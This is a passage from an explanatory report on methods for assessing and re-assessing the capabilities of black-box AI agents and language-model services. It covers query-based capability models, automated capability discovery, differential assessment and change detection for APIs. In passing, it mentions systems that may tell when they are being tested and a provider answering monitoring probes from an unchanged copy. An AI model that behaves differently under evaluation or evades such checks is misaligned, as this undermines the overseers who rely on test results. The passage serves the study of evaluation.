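The café robot was the most realistic. Its simulator tracked the exact position and angle of every object, and separate software turned each capability into arm and wheel movements. QACE still learned an accurate description using its five predicates.

On the other four systems, the researchers compared QACE with GLIB, a method that picks goals, has the system try to reach them and learns from what happens. GLIB-G uses goals about particular objects, such as "box 3 is on box 5", and GLIB-L uses more general ones. All the methods trained on one problem with at most seven objects and were then tested on problems with twice as many. Each method ran 30 times on each system, for up to four hours per run.

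GLIB-G's accuracy eventually levelled off. QACE reached the same accuracy with at most 4 per cent of the samples (a sample is one observed action and its result). Its final description of the more complex systems was also more accurate. GLIB-L took so long to choose goals that it processed few samples before time ran out.

The error scores in this comparison are useful for ranking methods, but they do not measure how often a user would be misled. For each of 3,500 test transitions, the researchers drew a random outcome from the learned description and checked whether it matched what had happened. Even a perfect description often fails this check, because two random draws from the same probabilities can differ. For pick-item, a perfect description would be marked wrong 46 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7² − 0.2² − 0.1²). When the researchers compared the probabilities directly, the difference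 between QACE's descriptions and the true ones was close to zero.

GLIB did slightly better on the warehouse robot. Verma and colleagues attribute this to the robot having just two capabilities, one of which always has the same outcome, which makes it easy to learn from a few observations. But their appendix lists four capabilities for the warehouse robot and only two for the driving agent, where QACE was faster. Their explanation may therefore be wrong, and it isn't clear when a simpler method would be good enough.

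### Does the simulator match the ward?

The virtual ward's dry floors are a problem for these descriptions too, because everything in them comes from the simulator. Repeating a query 10,000 times would give a more precise estimate of what happens in the simulator, but it wouldn't remove the error about the real ward. Verma, Marpally and Srivastava acknowledge that mistakes in a simulator's design carry over to the results, and suggest that other researchers could address this by formally verifying simulators.

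The hospital might not have a simulator. The QACE researchers note that users may lack access to one, and that QACE can query a system directly where safety is not at stake. They do not say when direct querying is safe.

Querying a real robot also takes time. If each query took five minutes, learning a description as large as Freecell's would take 45 hours, even without repeats. Staff would have to set up every starting situation by hand, including ones they would rather avoid, such as a robot that loses power in a doorway.

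If a system can predict the results of its own actions, an assessor could ask it what would happen if it carried out a given plan, without needing an external simulator. As Verma, Marpally and Srivastava point out, the resulting description would then reflect the system's assessment of itself. For example, a robot that overestimates its grip would pass that error on to the user.

An assessor can also infer what a system expects from the choices it makes. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, builds on an earlier proof that this can work. Suppose the assessor gives the café robot a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. It can turn left and then succeed in at most six of its next ten attempts at pick-item, or turn right and then succeed in more than six. If the true success rate is 0.7, turning right is the better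 choice, with a 65 per cent chance of meeting the goal. If the assessor raises the threshold from six to seven, turning left becomes better, with a 62 per cent chance. A robot that switches direction between these two thresholds is acting as if about seven attempts in ten succeed, and the assessor can infer this just by seeing which way it turns.

The earlier proof covered systems that never choose at random and can see their whole surroundings. Cifuentes removes both restrictions. For systems that choose partly at random, the error of the estimate is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of attempts named in the goal. However, the system must already be nearly as good as possible at a large family of long and complicated goals. It must also be able to get from any situation to any other, which a robot that can break things cannot do. The method is of limited help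 to a hospital, which mainly wants to know where its robot falls short, because it estimates how the surroundings behave and assumes the robot is already highly competent.

### What the predicates leave out

The user's predicates may miss something important. Suppose the robot picks up trays successfully 90 per cent of the time with the lights on and 30 per cent with them off, and no predicate mentions light. If half the tests take place in the dark, QACE will report a success rate of about 60 per cent. Night staff who relied on that figure would trust the robot too much, and day staff would trust it too little.

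The QACE paper shows that an incomplete vocabulary affects the list of possible outcomes less than it affects their probabilities. If the user supplies only some of the predicates needed, the preconditions and effects in the description are still correct, but others may be missing. The probabilities are guaranteed only when the vocabulary is complete, and the user has no simple way to check that.

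Somebody also has to determine whether each predicate is true. A simulator can supply the answer exactly, but on a ward it would come from cameras and other sensors. Suppose an image classifier is right 98 per cent of the time for each predicate and its errors are independent. It would get every predicate right 90 per cent of the time in a situation with five predicates, but only 49 per cent of the time in one with 35, as in Sokoban. The Agent Interrogation Algorithm discards candidates permanently, so one misread situation could eliminate the correct candidate. Verma, Marpally and Srivastava list noisy detection as future work.

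Both algorithms also assume full observability, meaning that nothing relevant is hidden. In practice, a camera may not show whether a closed drawer contains the right drug. *Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) presents a method that relaxes this assumption. It learned preconditions and effects from sequences of images in six puzzle and transport domains. The researchers covered random parts of the images in some tests and the area where the action took place in others. They report that the method coped well with the missing information. But it learns from recordings, up to 2,250 per domain, and does not choose its own tests, so it cannot find out what happens in conditions that the recordings leave out, such as darkness.

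### Could a rare exception go unnoticed?

Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) show in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* that 68 queries can establish how a delivery agent behaves in every possible situation only with further assumptions. Without them, a system could be correct in almost every case and make all its errors in a few cases that nobody tests. They prove that, for a broad class of programs, the number of queries a tester needs grows with the total number of cases divided by the number of errors. Choosing each query based on earlier answers does not help.

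Twenty predicates can distinguish about a million situations. If a robot misbehaves in exactly one of them, a random sample of 535 different situations has a 0.05 per cent chance of including it.

The Agent Interrogation Algorithm's guarantee depends on the STRIPS format, which does not allow exceptions for individual objects. Loading has one set of preconditions that applies to every package, truck and location, so a test with one package is evidence about all packages. If the real agent will not load at one depot for a reason that no predicate captures, its behaviour does not fit the format and the guarantee no longer applies. The assessor might never notice, because the planner has no reason to try that depot.

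Wu and colleagues' result concerns correctness in every case. Average performance is easier to establish, because testing the system on a random sample of the conditions of use is enough, however the system works inside. A hospital could therefore query the robot to learn its general rules, and run random trials on typical errands to check how well those rules predict what happens.

The STRIPS format is also a poor match for agents built on language models, whose behaviour may not follow short lists of conditions. *Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities* (Bramblett, Karia and colleagues, 2025) allows conditions of any logical form. In one example, a household robot can clean a room if it has the vacuum cleaner and is either charged or already at the charger. QACE cannot express this condition because it contains an "or". The newer method covers agents based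 on language models and on models that also process images. It finds capabilities by observing the agent, so it does not need a list of them in advance. The next section discusses the problem of finding capabilities.

Allowing "or" in conditions leaves too many possibilities for a few tests to narrow down to one. With five predicates, there are 3<sup>5</sup>, or 243, ways to write a condition as a simple list. If "or" is allowed, there are 2<sup>32</sup>, or more than four billion, different conditions, because each of the 32 possible situations can be included or left out.

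Bramblett and colleagues deal with this by keeping two descriptions. The pessimistic one predicts a result only in situations where the assessor has seen it. The optimistic one also predicts that result in every situation where tests have not shown a different result. The method looks for policies that would lead to very different results under the two descriptions, because those policies lead to the situations the assessor knows least about. At the end, the user receives the pessimistic description. This is the safer choice, but it may make no prediction when a nurse consults it about a new situation.

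The method still needs a user vocabulary, a fully observable environment and a simulator that can return to any earlier situation. In a simulator, an assessor can restore a broken vial by reloading a saved state, which is impossible in a real ward.

### Will the system behave the same way in use?

A capability model is useful only if the system behaves on the ward as it did when queried. That is a fair assumption for a planner that runs the same code in both places, but a weaker one for a system that can tell when someone is testing it, which a later section discusses. If an update changes the system, an assessor can rerun Verma, Marpally and Srivastava's algorithm from scratch, though there are ways to retest that take less work.

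Memory can make QACE's estimates unreliable even without an update, because they assume independent runs, and the runs of an agent that remembers earlier trials may not be independent. The assessor can fix this by clearing the agent's memory before every run. But the resulting description then applies to an agent with an empty memory, and may not hold for the robot once it has accumulated six months of memories on the ward.

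## How can assessment reveal capabilities that nobody listed?

The Agent Interrogation Algorithm and QACE both start from a list that someone must supply. The maker of a hospital robot could list "roll forward", "turn left" and "close the gripper", but the ward could not tell from that list whether the robot can clear away a breakfast tray. *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2022) describes a way to find such abilities without knowing them in advance.

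### Actions and capabilities

The main example is a small video game based on *The Legend of Zelda*. A hero called Link moves around a grid. To win, he must defeat a monster called Ganon, pick up a key and leave through a door. An AI agent controls Link with the keyboard. W, A, S and D turn or move him, and E picks up the key or defeats Ganon, depending on which he is facing.

The keystrokes are the agent's primitive actions, the choices open to it at each step. A capability is something the agent can bring about by combining these actions, such as defeating Ganon. Whether it can do so depends on the program that chooses the keystrokes. If that program cannot find a way round a wall, Link never reaches Ganon. An update to the program may fix this, or break something that used to work, but the available keystrokes stay the same. An assessor who compared only the lists of actions before and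 after the update would therefore find no difference.

### From a recorded game to a list of candidates

The method needs the agent, a simulator and the user's predicates. The Zelda-like game has seven predicates, including "Link has the key", "Ganon is alive" and "this cell is empty". None of them records which way Link is facing. The first half of the method works like this:

1. The assessment program gives the agent random tasks, each with a starting situation and a situation to reach. It records every situation the agent passes through.
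2. It translates the record into the user's predicates and deletes repeats. If Link faces right and the agent presses W, he only turns to face up. No predicate changes, so this keystroke disappears from the record.
3. It stores each remaining change as a candidate capability. In one such change, "Ganon is alive" becomes false and Ganon's cell becomes empty.
4. It replaces the names of objects with placeholders and merges the candidates that match. Defeating Ganon in cell 5 and defeating him in cell 9 become one capability, which involves a player, a monster and two cells.

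In the Zelda-like game, this produced six capabilities: going next to Ganon, going next to the key, going next to the door, defeating Ganon, picking up the key and opening the door.

Their descriptions are still incomplete. In the record, Ganon was alive every time Link defeated him, but the record alone cannot show whether he had to be. It also doesn't show effects that were already true beforehand, because nothing changed.

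### Waypoint queries

The program fills these gaps with distinguishing queries, as in the previous section, but here each query gives the agent a series of situations, called waypoints, and the agent tries to get from each one to the next in its own way. The program cannot use an instruction like "defeat Ganon" because the agent works only in keystrokes, and it cannot send a fixed list of keystrokes because the right ones depend on where Link is standing.

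Suppose one candidate description requires Ganon to be alive and another requires him not to be. The first waypoint shows Link next to a living Ganon, and the second shows the same scene without Ganon. The agent gets from the first waypoint to the second. The description that requires Ganon not to be alive rules this out, so the program discards that description.

Verma and colleagues tried this on four games with two types of agent. One type searched for a route to each waypoint, and the other followed rules the researchers had written by hand. The rule-following agents almost always needed more queries, because their rules would not take them through many of the waypoints. Both types needed more queries on larger grids.

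The researchers prove that the finished description agrees with everything in the record and that the agent can do everything it lists. The proof assumes that actions always have the same result, that nothing relevant is hidden and that the user's predicates can express the capabilities. It also assumes that whenever two situations look the same in the user's vocabulary, the agent can get from one to the other. Link meets this condition for direction because he can always turn round. A hospital robot might not meet it if no predicate mentions its wheels, because a robot with a broken wheel would then look the same as a working one but could not repair itself.

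A further proof shows that if every possible change has some chance of appearing in the record, the probability of finding every capability that the predicates can express approaches 1 as the record grows. The experiments were far from that limit, because the record for each game and grid size came from one randomly generated game.

### Can lay users read the result?

Verma and colleagues recruited 108 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay, and randomly divided them into two groups of 54. Everyone read the rules of the game. One group then read descriptions of the five keystrokes, while the other read descriptions of the six capabilities, which the researchers had put into English using templates.

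Participants first chose a short label for each description from a list. They then answered five questions, each with a picture of the game at the start and another at the end. They had to choose, from five options, the sequence of keystrokes or capabilities that would lead from one to the other. A sixth question contained its own answer, and the researchers discarded anyone who got it wrong. This left 41 people in the keystroke group and 43 in the capability group. (The paper gives the number discarded as 23, but these figures imply 24.)

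The capability group gave more correct answers and took less time. The difference in time was statistically significant for all five questions (p < 0.05). The researchers do not report a significance test for accuracy.

For four of the six capabilities, everyone in the capability group chose the right label. For going next to the door, 91 per cent were right and the rest chose "go next to wall". For picking up the key, 84 per cent were right and the rest chose "break key".

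The study is reasonable evidence that members of the general public can read short descriptions of a simple game once someone has explained the rules. But lists of keystrokes are an easy alternative to improve on. Some of the answers offered to the keystroke group were a dozen or more keystrokes long, so part of the difference in time may reflect how long it takes to follow them. Since nobody would give a nurse a list of a robot's motor commands, a better comparison would be with the robot's manual or an hour spent watching it work.

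The participants also had an easier job than a nurse would, because they did not have to choose the predicates, notice that a capability was missing or decide whether to trust the agent. If one nurse in six confused picking something up with breaking it, the descriptions would need more work before a ward could rely on them.

### Letting one language model test another

A chatbot can write a contract, solve a riddle or translate a poem, and nobody has a short list of predicates that covers all of this. People usually explore a new model by trying things on it. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) gave this job to a language model, which they call the scientist. They call the model under test the subject, and the same model can play both roles.

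In each round of Automated Capability Discovery (ACD), the scientist sees some earlier tasks and invents a new "task family", which consists of two related tasks with instructions and a small program to score the answers. If a program cannot check the answer, as with a short story, GPT-4o judges it. The scientist can revise its proposal up to five times, partly in response to how the subject does. GPT-4o then compares the proposal with the five most similar earlier ones and rejects it if it isn't "interestingly new". The subject attempts each task five times and must succeed in at least 60 per cent of attempts.

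In one run, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was both scientist and subject. The run's 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 tasks that passed the novelty check. Software sorted them into 25 clusters, such as writing code, interpreting legal texts and solving puzzles. The run cost about $450, or 34 cents per new task.

Some results were surprising. GPT-4o solved a 17-clue logic puzzle that the researchers could not find online. But when told to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise them and replace "dog" with "cat", it did not replace "dog".

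### Did people agree with the automatic scores?

Lu and colleagues paid people who had used chatbots to check the tasks and the answers. They judged 92.2 per cent of the tasks to be clear and valid. Their agreement with the automatic scoring had an F1 score of 0.86. F1 combines precision (the share of answers passed by the automatic scorer that people also passed) and recall (the share of answers passed by people that the scorer also passed):

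F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If precision and recall were both 0.86, people would have failed 14 of every 100 answers that the scorer passed. But the scorer was slightly too generous, so its precision was somewhat lower than its recall. It also failed some correct answers, such as GPT-4o's solutions of 1 and −2.5 for 2*x*² + 3*x* − 5 = 0.

The human judges and the automatic scorer agreed less on tasks that people rated as very difficult. The harder the task, the less often people thought GPT-4o had succeeded, whereas the automatic success rate hardly changed. This suggests that the scorer was too lenient on hard tasks, but the human judges had at most two minutes per task and may have been wrong.

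One of the paper's own examples shows how a faulty task can go unnoticed. The task describes an object from the front, side and top. Read literally, the front view gives a height of seven units and the side view gives five. GPT-4o replied that the object was a pyramid three units high with a total height of five units. Lu and colleagues present this as a surprising success at spatial reasoning. I would not count it as a success, because the task has no consistent answer and the reply contradicts itself.

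### How much depends on the scientist?

When Lu and colleagues replaced the scientist with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and kept GPT-4o as the subject, they got 2,873 new tasks in 46 clusters. GPT-4o still decided which tasks were new. The first run had therefore missed many tasks, even though three shorter runs with different random seeds had produced similar collections. Repeating a search with the same scientist can make it seem more complete than it is. Lu and colleagues recommend using several scientists and running ACD alongside existing safety tests.

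Newer models have since replaced all the models in these experiments, so GPT-4o's trouble with the dog is weak evidence about current systems. Newer scientist models may also write better tasks. The approach is still in use in *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026), which extends ACD's instructions for inventing tasks.

### Choosing which capability to test next

ACD chooses its next task by novelty, while Active Learning for Capability Evaluation (ACE), the system presented in *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli, 2025), chooses by uncertainty. In ACE, a scientist model divides a subject such as mathematics into areas and then into capabilities, such as solving linear equations. It also writes test questions and answers, and a model then checks both in a further pass.

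ACE turns the description of each capability into a point on a map, with similar capabilities close together. It then tests a few capabilities and predicts the scores of the others from the scores of their neighbours. The statistical method, called a Gaussian process, also gives the uncertainty of each prediction. In the simplest case, with one earlier test and no measurement error, the share of the original uncertainty (measured as variance) that remains at a distance *d* from that test is

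1 − exp(−*d*²/*l*²)

where *l* is a distance that sets how quickly scores can change across the map. At half of *l*, 22 per cent of the uncertainty remains. At twice *l*, 98 per cent remains, so the test reveals almost nothing about that capability.

Afkanpour and colleagues compared two rules for choosing the next test. The first picks the capability with the most uncertain score, and the second picks the one whose test would most reduce uncertainty across the whole map. They tried both on o3-mini, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced, using half of 78 mathematical capabilities for testing and half to check the predictions. ACE's uncertainty fell faster under the second rule, but its prediction errors fell similarly under both.

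The formula uses the distance from the earlier test but not that test's score. The same is true with many tests, as long as *l* and the other settings stay fixed. If a model unexpectedly fails at fractions, the failure doesn't directly lead ACE to test more capabilities near fractions. It affects the next choice only if the program re-estimates its settings. The rules in this experiment are good for spreading tests evenly but less suited to finding failures, and Afkanpour and colleagues note that other goals may call for other rules.

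ACE also assumes that similar capabilities have similar scores. Without some such connection, choosing tests selectively can't save much work. Wu and colleagues prove that the number of tests needed to estimate a system's performance in each of *m* unrelated environments grows in proportion to *m*, even when the tester chooses each test after seeing earlier results. ACE's full question set averages 109 questions per capability, enough to estimate a success rate to within about 9 percentage points. If the 78 capabilities were unrelated, an assessor would need all 8,529 questions to reach that precision for every capability.

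The questions were mostly sound. Afkanpour and colleagues solved 180 of them by hand and found that 172 of the scientist's solutions were correct. The automatic check rejected seven of the eight wrong solutions, but also 14 correct ones. Many questions on the same capability were very similar, so 109 questions may cover less than 109 more varied ones would.

In these experiments, ACE chose from a list that the scientist had already written. This saved people from writing the list themselves, but ACE could not find a capability that the scientist left out. The researchers plan to let ACE add capabilities during testing.

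### Comparing the approaches

| | Verma and colleagues' method | ACD | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user reads | Conditions and results in the user's own terms | A report on successes and failures by topic | Scores for named capabilities |
| Guarantee | The agent can do what the description lists, under strict assumptions | None | An estimate of uncertainty that depends on a smooth map |
| Coverage | Changes that the user's predicates can express | Text tasks that the scientist thinks of | Capabilities that the scientist lists in one subject |
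| Main cost | A simulator, code for the predicates and the queries | Fees for using the models, about $450 for 5,000 rounds | Fees for writing and answering about 109 questions per capability |

The first method gives the most useful answer for a nurse with a particular errand, because it identifies what has to be true before the robot can do the job. A good score on "planning tasks" would not tell her that. But the method cannot detect anything that the user's predicates leave out, such as noise that wakes patients at night. A scientist model might identify noise as a possible problem, since it draws on a huge range of text, but it could not guarantee that the robot is quiet.

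The newer method by Bramblett and colleagues, which also works on agents built on language models, first explores the simulator at random to find some capabilities, then adds any others it finds during its queries. Its descriptions include side effects. In one example, the household robot succeeds in cleaning a room 75 per cent of the time, but it also runs out of charge 75 per cent of the time. A user who asked only whether it could clean would not learn that it often needs help afterwards.

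The method still limits what counts as a capability. In their experiments, Bramblett and colleagues considered only goals with one statement, such as "the room is clean". With 20 predicates that each describe one fact, there are 40 such goals, because each fact can be true or false. If goals can combine statements, as in "the room is clean and the robot is charged", there are about 3.5 billion possible goals. The researchers suggest that users could help choose the relevant ones.

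### What if the search finds nothing?

An assessment that fails to find a capability does not show that the system lacks it. After 5,000 rounds with GPT-4o in both roles, about one in five of ACD's proposals was still new, so the search had not finished. A record of random tasks can also miss rare capabilities, just as a series of successful trials can miss rare failures.

Even when the assessor tries the right task, the system may fail for reasons that would not apply in actual use. ACD gave each model it tested one set of instructions, with no chance to ask questions, and limited its replies to 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 English words. A user might give clearer instructions, divide the job into steps or connect the model to other software.

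The pass mark can hide a capability as well. Suppose a model succeeds at a harmful task in one attempt out of five on average. ACD would usually record a failure, because the model has only a 6 per cent chance of succeeding in three or more of ACD's five attempts. Yet it has a 67 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in those five, and a person who wants to do harm can keep trying.

Once somebody has named a capability, an assessor can test for it directly. If many independent attempts in realistic conditions all fail, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the success rate in those conditions. An assessor cannot calculate such a limit for a capability that nobody has thought of.

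## How much must be tested again when the system changes?

Suppose the hospital has built a capability model of its robot, and the maker then installs new software. The staff could keep using the old model, which may now be wrong, or learn a new one from scratch, which can take hundreds of queries for a large system. Differential assessment usually takes fewer queries, because the assessor starts from the old model and tests mainly what may have changed.

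*Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents* (Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava, 2022) presents a program for this called DAAISy (Differential Assessment of AI Systems). It needs the old description, a short record of the updated system's behavior and a simulator for queries. As in the Agent Interrogation Algorithm, the description lists each action's preconditions and effects, with a blank for each place where a predicate might appear.

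### The rover and its battery

The paper's example is a battery-powered rover that collects rock samples. It used to be able to do this whenever its battery was at least half charged, but after an update it can do so only on a full battery. Mission planners who haven't heard about the change would keep sending it out half charged, and would struggle to collect enough samples.

DAAISy starts by comparing the old description with the record. Suppose the record contains one successful sample collection, which the updated rover began with a full battery and finished with a half-full one. In the old description, collecting a sample leaves the battery on reserve. The battery was not on reserve afterwards, so that effect can no longer be right. DAAISy makes the same comparison for every predicate and every recorded action, and flags the blanks whose old values conflict with the record.

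The record can also fill in some blanks without a query. If the rover collected one sample in sunlight and another in shade, sunlight is not a precondition for collecting samples.

For the other flagged blanks, DAAISy takes a recorded situation in which the action worked, removes the statement in doubt and has the system try the action again. Here it removes "the battery is full" and the rover fails to collect the sample, so a full battery must be a precondition. If the record has no example of an action, DAAISy uses a planner to find a distinguishing query, as the earlier algorithm did.

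### Why are lost abilities harder to see?

A new ability appears in the record as soon as the system uses it. For example, if the rover collected a sample on a quarter charge, that would contradict the old description. But a lost ability may not appear in the record at all. If the update had only raised the required charge, every successful sample would start on a full battery. The old description also allows this, so DAAISy would flag nothing.

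Nayyar and colleagues deal with this by putting the system in an "optimal planning mode", in which it always takes the fewest possible steps. According to the old description, a half-charged rover beside a rock can collect a sample in one step. The updated rover recharges first, taking two steps. Since it would not take an unnecessary step in this mode, the one-step plan must no longer work.

To find such cases, DAAISy uses the old description to work out the shortest plan between pairs of recorded situations. If that plan is shorter than what the system did, DAAISy finds the first step where they differ. Either the system can no longer take the planned step there, or the step no longer has the same result. DAAISy then flags all the blanks for that action and fills them in using queries.

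In ordinary operation, a longer plan is weaker evidence of a lost ability. A delivery robot that makes a detour may no longer be able to use a lift, or may just have planned badly. To rule out bad planning, the hospital would probably need the maker's help to put the robot in a mode where it plans optimally. The hospital could instead query every old ability directly, but that would take nearly as much work as starting the assessment again.

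### How many queries does it save?

The researchers tested DAAISy on six domains from the International Planning Competition. They treated each standard domain as the updated system and randomly altered its description to produce an "old" one. The record contained only ten actions. The table shows four of the domains, with half of the blanks changed.

| Domain | Blanks | Average queries from scratch | Average queries with DAAISy |
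|---|---|---|---|
| Miconic (an elevator carries passengers) | 36 | 32 | 7.7 |
| Blocksworld (a robot arm stacks blocks) | 52 | 40 | 11.4 |
| Termes (a robot builds structures) | 134 | 115 | 27 |
| Rovers | 402 | 316 | 61 |

The third column shows how many queries the Agent Interrogation Algorithm needed to reach the same accuracy as DAAISy. Across all six domains, DAAISy used between 19 and 43 per cent as many queries. DAAISy also used fewer queries when the system had changed less.

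DAAISy saves testing but may not fill every blank correctly, whereas the Agent Interrogation Algorithm eventually does. DAAISy's descriptions were nearly accurate for Blocksworld and one other domain when up to 40 per cent of the blanks had changed. With more than half changed, at least 70 per cent of the blanks were right in five of the six domains. With every blank changed, at least half were right in all six. These results are much better than keeping the old description, but in a description with 402 blanks, 70 per cent accuracy means about 120 mistakes.

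The mistakes come from blanks that the program never flagged, since it is guaranteed to fill flagged blanks correctly. A record of ten actions is too short to reveal every change. A hospital could supply a much longer one, because the robot adds to it on every errand, but the staff still wouldn't know when it was long enough or how much the update had changed. Nayyar and colleagues do not settle when an assessor should discard the old description and start again. For an action that could injure someone, such as handing over medicine, it would be safer to test every blank again, including those the program didn't flag.

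DAAISy also assumes that each action always has the same result, that nothing relevant is hidden, and that the same predicates describe the system before and after the update.

### Has the model behind a chatbot changed?

The hospital knew that its robot had new software, but the provider of a language model can change the model without telling anyone. For example, it can train the model further, store the model's numbers at lower precision to save money (quantisation), or rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, cite three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with a modified system prompt. The company blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

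A provider's own tests can miss a problem. In September 2025, Anthropic published a postmortem on degraded responses from its Claude models. Users had reported the degradation, but Anthropic's internal evaluations had missed it.

An obvious check is to give the model the same tests on two dates. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou did this with versions of ChatGPT in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, using several benchmarks. Critics objected that the study confused changed behaviour with lost capability. If a model starts adding an explanation before its code, for example, a program that runs the whole reply as code will report an error, even though the code is as good as before. A user whose software expects only code still has a problem, but she can fix it by changing her instructions, which wouldn't restore a lost ability.

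Chauvin and colleagues add that the versions in the 2023 study were openly different releases, and that such testing takes thousands of queries. The study is therefore a poor model for checking every week whether a supposedly fixed version has changed.

### Comparing replies from two dates

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the problem as a two-sample test, a statistical method for deciding whether two sets of data could have come from the same source. A user can apply it to a chatbot like this:

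1. In January, she sends the chatbot a fixed set of prompts several times each and saves the replies.
2. In June, she sends the same prompts with the same settings.
3. She compares pairs of replies to the same prompt, counting the positions at which both have the same word or character.
4. She works out whether replies from the same month are more alike than replies from different months.

Collecting several replies per prompt allows for random variation in the model's wording. The test statistic is

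(average similarity within January) + (average similarity within June) − 2 × (average similarity between January and June)

Suppose two replies from the same month agree at 12 positions on average, and two from different months agree at 9. The statistic is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. The statistic should be close to zero if the model has not changed.

To see whether 6 is large, the user mixes all the replies together, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates the statistic, repeating this many times. If fewer than 5 per cent of the random splits give a value of at least 6, she concludes that the model has changed. When the model has not changed, the test has a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, so someone who ran it every week would get two or three false alarms a year. The next section covers alarms that allow for repeated checks.

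Gao and colleagues measured how often the test detects changes they had made themselves. They used 25 prompts that each asked the model to continue a fragment of Wikipedia, and collected an average of ten replies per prompt. The median detection rate was 77.4 per cent for quantised and watermarked models. (A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that lets a provider recognise its own text.) The test also detected further training more than half the time, even when the training data was computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. It was much worse at detecting a modest cut in numerical precision, from 32 bits to 16.

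In the summer of 2024, three researchers tested 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. Eleven gave replies that differed detectably from those of the downloaded models, and each check cost less than a dollar. Some of the differences were as large as those between different models. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, a provider whose services passed every test. Their paper discloses this and says no provider saw the results before publication.

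The Llama study compared each service with a trusted copy of the model. Users of a closed model have no such copy, so they need to save replies for comparison before they suspect a change. A hospital that uses a chatbot, for example, should save several replies to each of its own typical prompts on the day it accepts the system. The choice of prompts matters, because Gao and colleagues found more differences with coding tasks and general instructions than with Wikipedia prompts.

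A positive result does not show that the system has become worse. On the coding tasks, the size of the difference between two services was only moderately related to the difference in their accuracy (*R*² = 0.39). In one comparison, two versions of a Llama model would have looked similar on accuracy alone, because both got fewer than 10 per cent of the tasks right, but one wrote incorrect code and the other wrote nonsense.

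Users of an agent may care more about which tools it chooses than about its wording. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the same kind of test to those choices. For a single repeated request, the statistic is the sum of the squared changes in how often the agent picks each tool. If a hospital's agent used to consult the drug database 90 per cent of the time and the web 10 per cent, and now does so 70 and 30 per cent of the time, the statistic is 0.2² + 0.2², or 0.08. A change in tool choice is easier to interpret than a change in wording, because a pharmacist can say which tool the agent should have used.

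### Testing with a single letter

Chauvin and colleagues found a much cheaper test for services that reveal some of the model's probabilities. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability, and these services return the logarithms of the highest ones. The researchers repeatedly send the letter "x", ask for one token in reply and save these values. They then compare the averages from two periods, again using random reshuffling to judge whether the difference is larger than chance would explain.

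The averages are needed because the values vary slightly even when the model stays the same. This can happen, for example, when the service processes a request alongside different requests from other customers or sends it to a different chip.

To compare methods, the researchers made 290 altered versions of five small open models. The one-letter test scored an area under the curve of 0.915 at telling altered versions from the originals, compared with 0.878 for a test made of 100 algebra questions and 0.670 for Gao and colleagues' test. The one-letter test could detect a single step of further training. Running it every hour would cost 14 cents a year at 2025 prices for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test and $332 for the algebra questions.

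The researchers then checked 189 real services from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, or a little under one per service per year. They counted only large, sudden shifts, so they may have missed smaller ones. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 were in models with public weights, which users might expect to be more stable.

Nobody has confirmed these changes. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply. The other two said they could not share details, though one of them, Nebius AI, added that it makes changes regularly. One of the 37 was probably a superficial change in how the service splits text into tokens.

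The one-letter test has other limits. Only 23 per cent of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the necessary probabilities. A provider could also recognise the query and answer it from an unchanged copy. A difference in the probability of the first token after "x" does not show whether a nurse's instructions will still work. Chauvin and colleagues suggest using the test as a cheap alarm that prompts a fuller investigation. The hospital could then rerun its own trials of the tasks that matter most.

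### What if the reviewers change too?

Many organisations rely on people to score an AI system's work, and *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) shows how this can mislead them. The paper studies Zara, an AI agent that conducts video job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1. Between March and August 2026, three reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews against a checklist that included interruptions, delays and sound quality.

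The average score barely changed, rising by 0.002 standard deviations a month. (A standard deviation measures how much scores vary from one recording to another.) But reviewer A worked alone only until 21 May, and then shared each later batch roughly equally with reviewer B. Within the same batch, B's scores were an average of 0.79 standard deviations lower than A's.

This was enough to hide the improvement. In the batch of 10 August, B scored 112 of the 260 recordings, or 43 per cent. Having B as a reviewer therefore lowered that batch's average by 0.34 (0.43 × 0.79). After adjusting for this, Zhang and Esposito estimate that the agent improved by 0.48 standard deviations between 9 May and 10 August, whereas the raw average rose by only 0.13. Reviewer A's scores, which need no adjustment, also show a clear improvement.

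B was far stricter than A about delays, but the two largely agreed on whether the video had frozen, and B was less likely than A to report a critical failure. The firm therefore could not have corrected the scores by adding the same amount to everything B marked. Reviewers seem to disagree most when judging matters of degree, such as how long a pause is too long.

Zhang and Esposito recommend keeping at least one reviewer the same across all batches and giving part of each batch to two reviewers, so that an assessor can distinguish changes in the agent from changes in who is scoring it. The same applies when a language model does the scoring, because a new version of the model is effectively a new reviewer.

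### How long do old results last?

The firm recorded three releases of new software for Zara during the study. The largest single jump in the agent's adjusted score, 0.34 standard deviations, came between 21 May and 1 June, about seven weeks after the most recent release. Evaluating the agent only after each release may therefore not be enough.

Zhang and Esposito could not determine why. Somebody may have changed a setting without recording it, or a supplier may have updated a model while keeping its name. The mix of people being interviewed had also changed. Software jobs, for example, rose from 17 to 27 per cent of interviews between March and May.

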